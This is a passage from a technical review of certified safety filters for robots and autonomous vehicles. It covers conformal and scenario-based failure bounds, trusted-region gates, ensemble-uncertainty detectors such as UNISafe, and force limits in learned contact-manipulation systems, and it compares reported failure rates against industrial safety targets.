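Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, recovered a statistical guarantee by counting failures. They draw N random starting states from the region that the network considers safe, simulate what happens from each, and count the k runs that end in failure. They then look for a failure rate ε and a small probability β that satisfy

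Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were ε. If this is at most β, the true rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. In practice this is the ordinary hold-out test, and with no failures and β = 5%, it gives the rule of three from the drawer example. Lin and Bansal derived the formula from both conformal prediction and scenario optimisation, an older method in control engineering, and proved that the conformal derivation reduces to the scenario one.

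The formula also lets developers accept a few failures in exchange for a larger region. In a simulation of three vehicles avoiding each other, a region with no observed failures was certified as 99.999% safe. Accepting some failures enlarged the region by about 45% but lowered the certified level to 99.974%, so the permitted failure rate rose 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%.

### Ignoring unlikely explanations of a person's behaviour

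*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the filter that Hu later certified. Its main example is a self-driving car approaching someone who is crossing the road. The car has to allow for either a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction across the road, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s in one direction. It also has to allow for nine possible destinations.

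The car assigns a probability to each hypothesis and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person moves. Once the probability of a Segway rider falls below 20%, the filter stops guarding against movements that only a Segway rider could make, but it resumes if the probability recovers. The state used to calculate V includes these probabilities, so V accounts for how quickly the car could detect a mistake.

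A home robot could use the same idea. If somebody at the counter is probably reaching for a cupboard, the filter could temporarily ignore the possibility that they will turn and walk towards the arm.

The filter's safety depends on the person never making a movement that the filter is currently ignoring, which the researchers call the inference hypothesis. In a simplified version with five quantities, they could calculate V accurately on a grid. The car had no failures in 1,000 trials when the hypothesis held, but it failed in 3.3% of trials when the person could also act on explanations that the car considered as little as 5% likely.

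The full version has 18 quantities and needs a neural network. Here the simulated person used a strategy trained to cause collisions.

| Filter | Failures, person within the inference hypothesis | Failures, person free to violate it | Trials finished safely within 10 seconds, hypothesis holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unlikely explanations | 5.7% | 36.4% | 94.1% |
| Guards against all explanations | 22.3% | 8.1% | 15.4% |

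The permissive filter is much more useful than the cautious one when its assumption holds, but much more dangerous when it doesn't. The cautious filter's 22.3% failure rate is surprising, because guarding against everything should be safer. It never failed in the simplified version, so its failures in the full version presumably come from errors in the learned network. A guarantee therefore has to cover errors in the learned V as well as wrong predictions about the person.

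### The trusted region

If developers apply Lin and Bansal's test to the whole system, and most failures happen in a few situations where the car misjudges the person, those failures lower the certified level for every situation. The developers' only remedy is to raise δ, which makes the filter more cautious everywhere, including in situations it already handles well.

Hu instead excludes situations where the prediction is likely to fail. A classifier takes the state at the start of an encounter, including the probability the car assigns to each hypothesis, and predicts whether the person will stay within the movements the filter guards against for the whole encounter. Hu trained it on a million simulated starting states. On 200,000 others, it rejected 4.67% and misclassified 0.92%.

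The trusted region contains the starting states that pass two checks:

V(z) ≥ δ and h(z) ≥ 0

Here z is the state together with the car's probabilities, and h is the classifier's score. Developers draw N starting states from this region, simulate each encounter with the filter running, and count k failures. Hu's theorem is

if Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, then P(failure | start in the trusted region) ≤ ε with confidence at least 1 − β

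If so few failures would be very unlikely at a failure rate of ε, the developers can be confident that at most a fraction ε of the encounters that start in the trusted region end in failure. The formula is the same as Lin and Bansal's, except that the starting states come from a different region.

If an encounter starts outside the region, the system either leaves the filter off and, for example, hands control back to a human driver, or switches to a more conservative filter. For a home robot, this would mean returning to the fallback limit.

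### What 20,000 simulated encounters showed

Hu compared the two approaches on the pedestrian example, with encounters of ten seconds, δ = 0.1 and a confidence of 99.999%.

| | Direct verification | Verification in the trusted region |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated encounters | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures | 438 | 107 |
| Failures with a wrong prediction of the person | 338 | 101 |
| Other failures | 100 | 6 |
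| Certified safety level | 97.34% | 99.21% |

The certified limit on failures fell from 2.66% to 0.79%. With direct verification, raising δ to 0.7 still certified only 98.7%.

Training the classifier for the trusted region took a million extra simulations, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But using those simulations for direct verification would have lowered its limit only to about 2.25%, because 438 failures in 20,000 is a rate of 2.19%.

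The drawback is that the system turns away some encounters. Hu reports that their share was about as low as the rate at which the classifier flags a prediction as likely to fail, 4.67% in its test. To certify the same safety level, direct verification needed a much larger δ and rejected far more encounters. The trusted region's advantage in certified safety, usually one to two percentage points, appeared at low to moderate values of δ.

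Of the 107 remaining failures, 101 came from wrong predictions about the person that the classifier failed to anticipate, so better prediction would help most.

Failures without a wrong prediction fell much more steeply, from 100 to 6, which is surprising because the classifier was trained only to recognise wrong predictions. It seems to have learned to avoid difficult encounters in general. Developers could perhaps train a classifier to predict failures directly. The theorem would still apply, because counting failures works for any region fixed before the test.

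The rejected encounters are much more dangerous than the rest. If the classifier also excluded about 4.7% of the starting states in the direct test, more than a third of those encounters must have ended in failure to produce the overall failure rate of 2.19%. Whatever takes over in the rejected encounters has to handle the hardest cases, and the certificate doesn't cover it. This is less of a problem for a robot arm that drops to a slow speed than for a car that hands control to its driver as someone steps into the road.

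### Why this is the right rate for a gate

Hu's test samples only cases in which the gate is open, so it avoids the drawer gate's misleading overall rate. It also counts actual failures, such as collisions or road departures, so nobody has to work out how many wrong predictions lead to harm.

Both choices matter because a calibrated threshold changes what the robot does. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) first used conformal prediction to correct a learned V that tended to overestimate safety. The corrected filter intervened earlier, so the vehicle encountered situations that were not in the calibration data. They therefore added a second step that counts failures of the complete system on new runs.

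Their simulated overtaking manoeuvre shows why the first step was not enough. Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. Five filters, trained identically except for their random starting weights, reduced this to between 2% and 22%. The worst of the five had the largest safety correction. Tabbara and colleagues think it took over so early that its safe driving policy had to handle situations that were not in its training. A more cautious threshold therefore does not guarantee a safer robot if the fallback behaviour is also learned.

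Hu's 0.79% is still a high failure rate. A robot with one such encounter an hour could fail nearly 8,000 times as often as the upper limit for PL d allows. Ordinary people are less dangerous than an opponent trained to cause collisions. In the 2023 tests, the permissive filter failed in 0.5% of trials with a simulated person walking to a destination and 5.7% of trials with the trained opponent. But a tenfold reduction in Hu's rate would still leave it hundreds of times too high.

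Certifying a rate of one failure in a million encounters at Hu's confidence level would take about 11.5 million runs without a failure. Lin and Bansal have already used 3.7 million runs in one analysis, so the main obstacle is the filter itself, which would first have to fail far less often.

### What the certificate leaves open

All 20,000 encounters involved the same simulated opponent, and the certificate applies only to encounters like those. Hu argues that an opponent trained to cause accidents is a demanding test, and that a less aggressive person should cause no more failures. The 0.5% figure supports this. But the argument doesn't cover people who behave unusually without being aggressive, such as a toddler who sits down in front of the robot. The jump from 5.7% to 36.4% shows how much the results depend on which movements the simulated person is allowed to make.

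This opponent also learned to keep the car uncertain by alternating between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider, which kept the car's probabilities close to even. Hu and colleagues describe one trial in which the car turned left, prompting the person to move in a way that revealed them as a pedestrian, and then passed safely on the other side. Few people at home, except perhaps children, would try to deceive a robot, but someone hesitating between the fridge and the sink produces similar evidence without meaning to. A robot arm should probably not try to determine the person's intent by moving suddenly to see how they react.

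Hu's basic procedure checks the trusted region only once, at the start. If the person does something unexpected four seconds later, the filter keeps running, and the certificate already accounts for any failures that follow. Hu suggests repeating the check for encounters that last longer than the tested ten seconds. This is sensible, but the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the later periods. The test drew starting states at random, while the states reached partway through an encounter depend on what the robot and person have already done, and more of them may be difficult.

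Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the filter throughout the run instead. After each step, their method compares the predicted safety value with the one calculated from the next observation. If the filter has overestimated safety, it intervenes earlier. In a simulated driving task with a target error rate of 10%, the method averaged 20 unsafe steps per 1,000, compared with 140 for a fixed threshold, but the car reached fewer goals (0.80 per run instead of 1.16). "Unsafe" here refers to the learned safety value, not to collisions.

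The guarantee is also weaker because it limits the average error rate over a long run, so errors may come in clusters. Huriot and colleagues call it "a soft safety guarantee". The method becomes more cautious after making errors, which is hard to accept if the first error could result in the robot hitting someone's head.

Finally, Hu assumes that the filter doesn't change the distribution of encounters. In simulation this is almost true by design, because the test runs already include the filter and an opponent who reacts to it. Real people may react differently. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) shows how a new robot policy can invalidate a guarantee calibrated under the old one.

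### Margins that follow the interaction

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, designed a filter that adjusts its safety margin ten times a second. It can therefore give the robot more room when a person becomes easier to predict, which a single check at the start cannot do. The filter is a margin selector, as the platoon study uses the term, whereas Hu's trusted region is an on-off gate.

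The filter limits how fast the robot may approach a one-metre circle around each person. It uses a number B that is negative if the robot is closing in too quickly for its current distance. B depends on what the person does next, so the robot can only predict it. The filter allows an action only if the predicted value, B̂, is at least λ, the safety margin.

Conformal risk control is a variant of conformal prediction that limits the average of a chosen loss instead of the share of misses. Gonzales and colleagues use

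L(λ) = max{0, |B − B̂| − λ}

which is the amount by which the prediction error exceeds the margin. Large misses therefore count for more than small ones, unlike in the drawer example. The method picks the smallest λ that keeps the average loss, plus a correction for the limited sample, at or below a target α. It gives some calibration data more weight than others, because successive moments of an encounter are not exchangeable.

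The researchers use Markov's inequality to turn the limit on average loss into a limit on the probability of danger. The inequality states that a non-negative quantity with a small average can rarely be large. For a failure probability γ per step, this requires an extra margin of at least α/γ on top of λ. They set α to 0.01, so 99% safety per step (γ = 0.01) would need an extra margin of at least 1. That is considerable, since the underlying measure, the squared distance minus one, is only 3 at two metres. The online algorithm appears to use λ alone.

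Even a 99% guarantee at each step would be modest over a whole encounter. An eight-second encounter has 80 steps, and if failures at different steps were independent, the chance of at least one would be 55%.

Gonzales and colleagues calculated suitable margins in simulation and trained a small neural network to reproduce them from features of the current situation, such as the distance between robot and person. During use, the network sets λ. The guarantee doesn't cover the network's errors, and they acknowledge that the robot missed the 99% target in their tests.

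The filter was tested in a simulated corridor, where a robot and a person approached each other head-on, and in simulated crowds based on recordings of real pedestrians.

| Method | Corridor: collisions | Corridor: goal reached | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for uncertainty | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adaptive margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

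The fixed margin made the robot safe but nearly useless in the corridor. In the crowd, it was worse than the adaptive margin on both measures, possibly because a robot that cannot get through spends longer among people who might walk into it. The adaptive filter sometimes slowed down and waited for a pedestrian to pass in situations where the filter without a margin cut across and collided.

These results are good for a navigation method, but they don't establish the intended safety level. The crowd figures come from 500 runs, 100 in each of five layouts, so 3.0% means 15 collisions. From this count, Lin and Bansal's formula gives an upper limit on the collision rate of about 4.6% per run, at 95% confidence, for that mix of layouts. Unlike the theorem, this limit accounts for errors made by the network that sets the margin.

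## Ensemble disagreement as a warning of unfamiliar situations

Hu's filter received the positions of the car and the pedestrian as numbers. A home robot must work from camera images, and its learned model may have been trained on nothing like the kitchen it is in. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore treat strong disagreement within an ensemble as a hazard. Their filter, UNISafe, steers a robot arm away from uncertain situations as well as known failures. Conformal prediction sets the threshold for strong disagreement using only familiar data, so the guarantee limits the rate of false alarms but not how often the filter misses unfamiliar situations.

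### A filter that avoids failures and uncertainty

UNISafe relies on a world model, a neural network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will change after an action. The network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. A classifier trained on recordings of safe and failed attempts then gives each latent state z a margin l(z), which is negative in a failure such as a collapsed tower. The filter's safety value resembles Hu's, without the opponent:

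V(z) = min{ l(z), max_a V(z′) }

Here a is the robot's next action and z′ is the predicted result. Like Hu's filter, UNISafe replaces any action that would bring V too close to zero.

The world model's predictions can be badly wrong where training data are scarce. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive on.

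UNISafe therefore trains a separate ensemble, with five networks for the arm and ten for the car, to predict the next latent state. Their disagreement u changes the margin to

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the threshold and κ a positive constant. Once u exceeds ε, the margin is negative, as if the tower had already fallen. V keeps the lowest margin along a predicted path, so the filter also avoids actions that would lead to high disagreement several steps later. If even the safest known action exceeds the threshold, the arm should halt and call for a person.

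### Lack of knowledge and randomness

An ensemble's predictions can be uncertain because each member is unsure or because the members contradict each other. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives the split for yes-or-no predictions as

H(p̄) = A + D

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.69 for even odds. p̄ is the average of the members' probabilities, and A is the members' average entropy. D is the remainder, H(p̄) − A, which comes from disagreement among the members.

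Suppose four models predict whether a person will reach for the left cupboard.

| Predicted probability of "left" | Total uncertainty | Within members (A) | Between members (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% from all four | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99% from two, 1% from two | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 99% from all four | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The first row matches the earlier example of a person who chooses on a whim. The second row suggests that the models lack relevant data. The third row looks the same whether the models are right or have all learned the same mistake.

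UNISafe applies this split to continuous predictions. Each member outputs a mean and a variance, and u is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. Seo and colleagues use Rényi entropy, which makes u quick to calculate because u then depends only on how much each pair of predictions overlaps.

If two members predicted positions 2 cm apart, each with a standard deviation of 5 cm, their predictions would overlap almost completely and u would be 0.02. With standard deviations of 0.5 cm, the same 2 cm gap would raise u to 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two members. A simpler measure, the variance of the members' means, would be the same in both cases.

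### Falling blocks and a Jenga tower

In the main simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The researchers tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
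| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Separating lack of knowledge from randomness did not make the arm safer here. The simpler measure, which does not separate them, led to slightly fewer failures but left far more attempts unfinished. For a gate, the benefit of separating them would be fewer false closings.

UNISafe helped more when the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The failure rate fell from 52% without a filter to 22% with UNISafe, but only to 49% with the filter for known failures. A 22% failure rate is still far too high for a safety function.

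The benefit also depends on how many failures the training data contain. When trained on 1,000 expert drives and 50 random ones, UNISafe classified the simulated car's situations as safe or unsafe with 93% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), compared with 84% for the filter without an ensemble. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

For the hardware test, a Franka arm with two cameras played Jenga, in which the player pulls a block from a tower and places it on top. The training data consisted of 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. The researchers replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had toppled the tower, this time with a filter running. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures, even though they had set that filter to intervene at a higher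 safety value.

The difference is large, but 8% is only four replays, and the 95% upper limit is about 17%. All 50 attempts were known to end badly, so the replays don't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good attempt. The blocks were also arranged as in the training data. Seo and colleagues say that the filter cannot reliably protect towers with entirely different arrangements, though it can detect that they are unfamiliar. In demonstrations, the arm kept going after the target block's colour changed and stopped after larger visual changes.

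### The error that the threshold limits

For Jenga, the researchers set the threshold from 30 recordings that they had kept out of training.

1. They calculated the disagreement at every step of each recording.
2. For each recording, they took the value that 90% of its steps did not exceed.
3. They sorted these 30 values and used the 28th smallest as ε, because 0.9 × 31 is 27.9.

A new recording of the same kind is guaranteed at least a 90% chance of keeping at least 90% of its steps at or below ε. If the filter checks all 15 camera images a second, a 20-second attempt has 300 steps, and it could still meet the condition with 30 of them above ε. With so few recordings, there is a 4% chance that fewer than 80% of familiar attempts meet the condition.

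The researchers decided against requiring every step to stay below the threshold, because the threshold would then be so high that too many unfamiliar steps would pass.

This calculation uses no unfamiliar data, so it can't limit how often unfamiliar situations go undetected. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only familiar data. They also argue that a step above the threshold is reliably unfamiliar because familiar steps rarely exceed it, but that doesn't follow if unfamiliar situations are even rarer. For example, if one attempt in 100 is unfamiliar and a tenth of the familiar ones raise an alarm, about ten alarms in eleven are false.

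The table compares three invented detectors on 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar attempts. Each flags at most 10% of the familiar attempts and so satisfies this kind of guarantee.

| Detector | Familiar attempts flagged (false closings) | Unfamiliar attempts passed (possible false openings) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises most unfamiliar attempts | 90 of 900 | 5 of 100 |
| Flags one attempt in ten at random | 90 of 900 | 90 of 100 |
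| Never flags anything | 0 of 900 | 100 of 100 |

Limiting false alarms makes sense for UNISafe because it makes a robot more cautious than it would otherwise be. If a gate loosened the robot's speed and force limits whenever disagreement was low, the same guarantee would limit how much time the owner loses but not the risk of injury.

In a test with the simulated car, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe from 5% to 56%. Yet the higher threshold satisfies the conformal guarantee more easily, because fewer familiar steps exceed it. To limit missed cases, developers need examples of them, and some failure detectors use recorded failures for this purpose.

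### When every member makes the same mistake

In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) credit deep ensembles to a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. The method became popular because it is simple and often works well.

Later studies questioned whether the benefit of ensembles comes from disagreement among their members. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that diversity among the members contributed little to uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, and that a single larger network could match the ensemble.

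Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a more basic reason for doubt. A network learns only the features its task requires, so it may be unable to tell a new kind of object from a familiar one. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier's internal representations of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats. A detector based on distance between representations ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles do not solve this problem, because their members learn the same task from the same data.

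Ensemble disagreement can miss a change in friction, which a photograph does not show. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested three predictors in a simulation where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They made the floor slippery partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an identical one on the normal floor. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its normal value, while disagreement fell by 23%. With a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, disagreement flagged only 2% of the slippery runs, so flagging 5% of runs at random would have caught more. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

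The ensemble failed because each predictor extracted the block's position from the images but did not use the block's response to the last push, which reveals the friction. Adding more predictors, or more varied ones, would not help if none of them used that response. The ensemble was small and much less thoroughly trained than the original model, but Khan and Šiljak found that the original did not use the response either.

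A model can also encode an unfamiliar input as a familiar one before the ensemble receives it. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a world model that reconstructs an unseen maze with the player and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training data. In a home, a model might similarly encode a toddler on the floor as a laundry basket. UNISafe's ensemble members all receive the same latent state, so their predictions could agree perfectly even though that state represents a basket instead of a toddler.

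Something similar can happen during a prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) used four simulated control tasks to study the type of world model that UNISafe uses. When 50-step predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, even as the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones. The predictions had moved back towards states common in training.

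Seo and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by measuring disagreement about each transition, because a predicted state can look familiar even when the step that led to it was wrong. In their car simulation, the filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe when its detector scored only the predicted states, compared with 5% for UNISafe. V also keeps the lowest margin along the path, so one flagged step makes the whole path count as unsafe. This wouldn't help if the prediction drifted gradually and no single step exceeded the threshold.

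Hansen and Wang's results are more encouraging about warning signals in general. They tested three signals, including how much a model's predictions vary when it starts from different random noise. All three tracked prediction error across 9,000 held-out sequences from 200 simulated tasks. However, those tasks were in the training data, so the results are weaker evidence about entirely new situations. Hansen and Wang also had to divide each signal by the amount of movement in the scene, because more movement raised all three. Khan and Šiljak likewise found that disagreement mainly followed how much the block was moving.

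In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compared UNISafe with their own method. They first added a slippery patch that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

In a second simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers changed the model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the five methods compared, but it flagged so many states that the arm often stalled. The method for setting the threshold therefore produced too many alarms for the arm, after producing too few for the car.

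Cao and Bansal also replayed recordings on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. UNISafe rescued many of the failed throws in which the arm jerked suddenly. It did much worse when the images were ten frames old, a delay of two-thirds of a second. Cao and Bansal suspect that the old images still looked familiar. With delayed images, the best existing method rescued half as many throws as their own filter, though each condition had only 20 failed throws.

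Their filter compares each prediction with the next observation. When recent errors are larger, it considers a wider range of states around its next prediction, and it judges the proposed action by the least safe of them. Khan and Šiljak found that this kind of prediction error roughly doubled on the slippery floor, so it does respond to hidden physical changes. But the error can only be measured after the robot has acted, which may be too late if the gate has already allowed a fast movement beside someone's hand.

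### Widening the margin as uncertainty grows

Yun and Azizan's ATOM-CBF adjusts a safety margin by degrees, where UNISafe uses a cut-off. A neural network estimates the distance and direction of an obstacle, and the filter allows for an error of

margin = φ × uncertainty

where φ is the largest ratio of actual error to estimated uncertainty in the calibration data. The filter calculates this for distance and direction and combines the two. This resembles conformal prediction, but the researchers deliberately give up its guarantee, because it would not hold for the unfamiliar inputs they want to handle.

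They tested two sources of uncertainty, an ensemble of five networks and SCOD. SCOD needs only one network and, like the motion predictor's monitors, measures how sensitive that network is to changes in its weights. A simulated model racing car learned to recognise round obstacles with a radius of up to half a metre, then encountered squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres.

| Filter, unfamiliar obstacles | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided |
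|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for uncertainty | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from the ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Each row covers 1,000 runs, so the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about 0.3% per run for both versions with a margin. Both versions also prevented all collisions in 100 simulated trials with a four-legged robot in fog, while the robot collided in 97 with the standard filter.

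The ensemble was slightly better at telling familiar from unfamiliar obstacles, but it made the car much less useful. On familiar obstacles, both methods gave an average distance allowance of about 16 to 18 cm. On unfamiliar ones, SCOD's uncertainty rose about 2.5-fold, which makes the allowance roughly 40 cm. The ensemble's uncertainty often rose tenfold or more, which implies an allowance of nearly two metres. A score that detects unfamiliar obstacles well can therefore still be a poor measure of how much space the robot needs.

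The SCOD version had no collisions, even though its error estimates were often wrong. The true distance was within the calculated range in only 21% of time steps, and the true direction was within its range in 54%. With a different obstacle or controller, errors like these might lead to a collision.

The treatment of outliers is more worrying for a gate. Before calculating φ for SCOD, the researchers removed about 15% of the calibration cases, those with unusually high or low uncertainty. They wanted to exclude cases with very low uncertainty but a substantial error, which would make φ enormous. Such confident mistakes are the kind that make a gate open when it shouldn't. When the researchers kept nearly all the cases, the car reached its goal in only 28% of runs.

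### How much a filter has to refuse

A filter can always avoid accidents by refusing every action. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a filter has to refuse because its latent state lacks the information needed to distinguish them from unsafe ones. Suppose a world model's latent state contains the position of a moving ball but not of a block that may be in its path. The filter can't distinguish a push that is safe because the block is elsewhere from one that causes a collision, so it has to refuse both or accept both.

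The researchers sort recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar pushes. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazardous action. They prove that any filter that accepts or rejects whole cells must reject at least this share of the safe actions to reject every recorded hazard.

Their test used a simulated maze with a ball, a randomly placed block and 3,000 recordings of random pushes. They compared three ways of producing the latent state and trained the same kind of classifier on each. They then calibrated each filter on hazards, the opposite of UNISafe's approach, which is right for a gate because it limits the chance of accepting a hazardous action. They set the threshold at the 11th smallest danger score from 598 hazardous actions, so a new hazard of the same kind has at most a 2% chance of acceptance.

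| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

The trained filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, because they can make different decisions within a cell. Still, the encoder with the lowest overlap produced the filter with the fewest refusals. With that filter, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter, and wall collisions fell from 37% to 6% of runs. Mootz and colleagues place UNISafe in the second group, whose safety labels made little difference here, but they did not test UNISafe itself.

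All three filters accept about 2% of hazards overall, but the first accepts 15% of those caused by the block. As with the drawers, the average hides a group for which the filter works badly. A filter that cannot detect the block still meets its target by rejecting enough of the hazards near walls.

Accepting 2% of hazardous actions is also far from meeting PL d. If a robot proposed one hazardous action an hour, it would carry out 0.02 an hour, 20,000 times the upper limit. Stricter calibration quickly increases the share of safe actions refused. When the filters accept only 0.2% of hazardous actions, the best one refuses 28% of safe actions and the first one 67%.

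The guarantee covers only hazards like those in the calibration set, which was collected from random pushes. A planner chooses actions to reach a goal, so its proposed actions may include a different mix of hazards. Mootz and colleagues leave this problem to future work. In their planner test, the filter that rejected the fewest safe actions also allowed the most wall collisions.

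## Force limits in contact tasks run by learned models

Most of the filters discussed so far keep a robot away from things it should not touch. A robot that plugs in a charger or peels a cucumber has to press on something, so the relevant limit is on force. One recent system lets a learned model raise its own force limit, others predict contact forces, and another calibrates predictions about contact. A calibrated force gate would require all three, but none of these systems combines them.

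### An agent that raises its own limit

In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that reads text and images, to two robot arms. Without further training, the model fully inserted 15 types of connector in 136 of 150 attempts. It also succeeded in all 40 trials of wiping and writing on a whiteboard, peeling vegetables and tipping an object upright. The model requests images and force readings, chooses a movement or a short series of them, and then repeats the process. In the connector tests, it made about one decision every 16 seconds.

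Contact can change within tens of milliseconds, so three faster mechanisms control the force between decisions.

1. Impedance control makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to a moving reference position. When a surface blocks the arm, the reference keeps moving into the surface, and the force grows with the distance between the two.
2. A soft limit, 10 newtons by default, stops the reference from moving deeper. Every 20 or 50 milliseconds, depending on the arm, the software drops any step that would push harder along an axis where the force already exceeds the limit.
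3. A hard limit of 50 newtons on the total force cancels the movement and any others in the queue.

The model can change the soft limit, following written instructions on when to do so. For connectors, the instructions set the limit at 10 newtons while the model slides the plug across the surface to find the opening, then 20 for pushing it in, or 25 for larger plugs. They allow the model to start pushing only when both wrist cameras show the plug filling the opening. In one recorded run, the model raised the limit after detecting that less of the plug's metal was visible and that the plug had moved more than 5 mm past the surface.

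This is a gate in that a learned model's judgement loosens a force limit, but the judgement has no measure of uncertainty, and Shan and colleagues do not report how often it was wrong. They do describe an HDMI socket with a hidden metal ring. A plug caught on the ring produces the same force as a fully inserted one, and the gripper's fingers can hide the difference from the cameras.

| Task on the real arms | Soft limit in the instructions | Median peak force |
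|---|---|---|
| Inserting connectors | 10 N, then 20 or 25 N | 15.0 to 24.0 N, depending on the connector |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 10 N | 15.5 N |
| Writing | 10 N | 10.8 N |
| Peeling | 12 N | 14.2 N |
| Tipping an object upright | 10 N | 17.1 N |

The peaks exceed the soft limit in several tasks. One likely reason is that the software checks each axis separately, so forces of 10 newtons along all three axes at once would combine to 17.3 newtons. It also reacts only after the force has passed the limit, and it never blocks rotations. A safety engineer would want the highest peaks rather than the medians, since up to half of the trials peaked above the median.

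The fast layers are essential for keeping force near the limit. In simulated insertions with a 20-newton limit, the highest sustained force was typically 21 newtons. When the researchers removed both the spring-like control and the soft limit, that force reached 76 to 103 newtons in eight of ten runs, because the model reacted too slowly even though it still received the force readings.

Even the hard limit is well below the 140 newtons that factory practice allows on a clamped hand. A wrong decision would therefore probably damage a connector before it injured anyone, although a metal plug could still exceed the pressure limits. So the experiments provide little evidence about raising a limit beyond what a person can tolerate.

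The slow decisions would be a bigger problem in a home. If the model raises the limit based on one image, a child could reach towards the socket in the 16 seconds or so before the model checks another. The connection to the model also dropped during some trials, and the soft limit presumably stayed wherever the model had last set it. A system for home use should lower the limit automatically unless new evidence supports keeping it raised.

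### Why limiting each step does not limit force

In *Facet-0*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to install computer parts, using about 1,000 hours of recordings that include forces at the robot's wrist. The model outputs its next movements and predicts the forces they will cause, but the robot receives only the movements. A controller running 200 times a second uses measured forces to regulate the contact. Another layer keeps the arm inside a permitted workspace and limits how far it moves in each step. Deng and colleagues state that they do not claim a certified limit on force.

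A simple spring calculation shows why the limit on each step does not provide one. Pressing a distance Δx further into something of stiffness k adds a force of

ΔF = k × Δx

Suppose each step is limited to 0.5 mm, the resolution of the model's finest movements. With a spring-like controller of 0.4 newtons per millimetre, the value in Shan and colleagues' simulation, one step adds 0.2 newtons. If a rigidly controlled robot presses on a person's clamped arm, with the stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre used earlier, the same step adds 15 newtons. Ten such steps take half a second at Facet-0's 20 updates a second and add 150 newtons, the factory limit for a clamped upper arm, even though each step is within the 0.5 mm limit.

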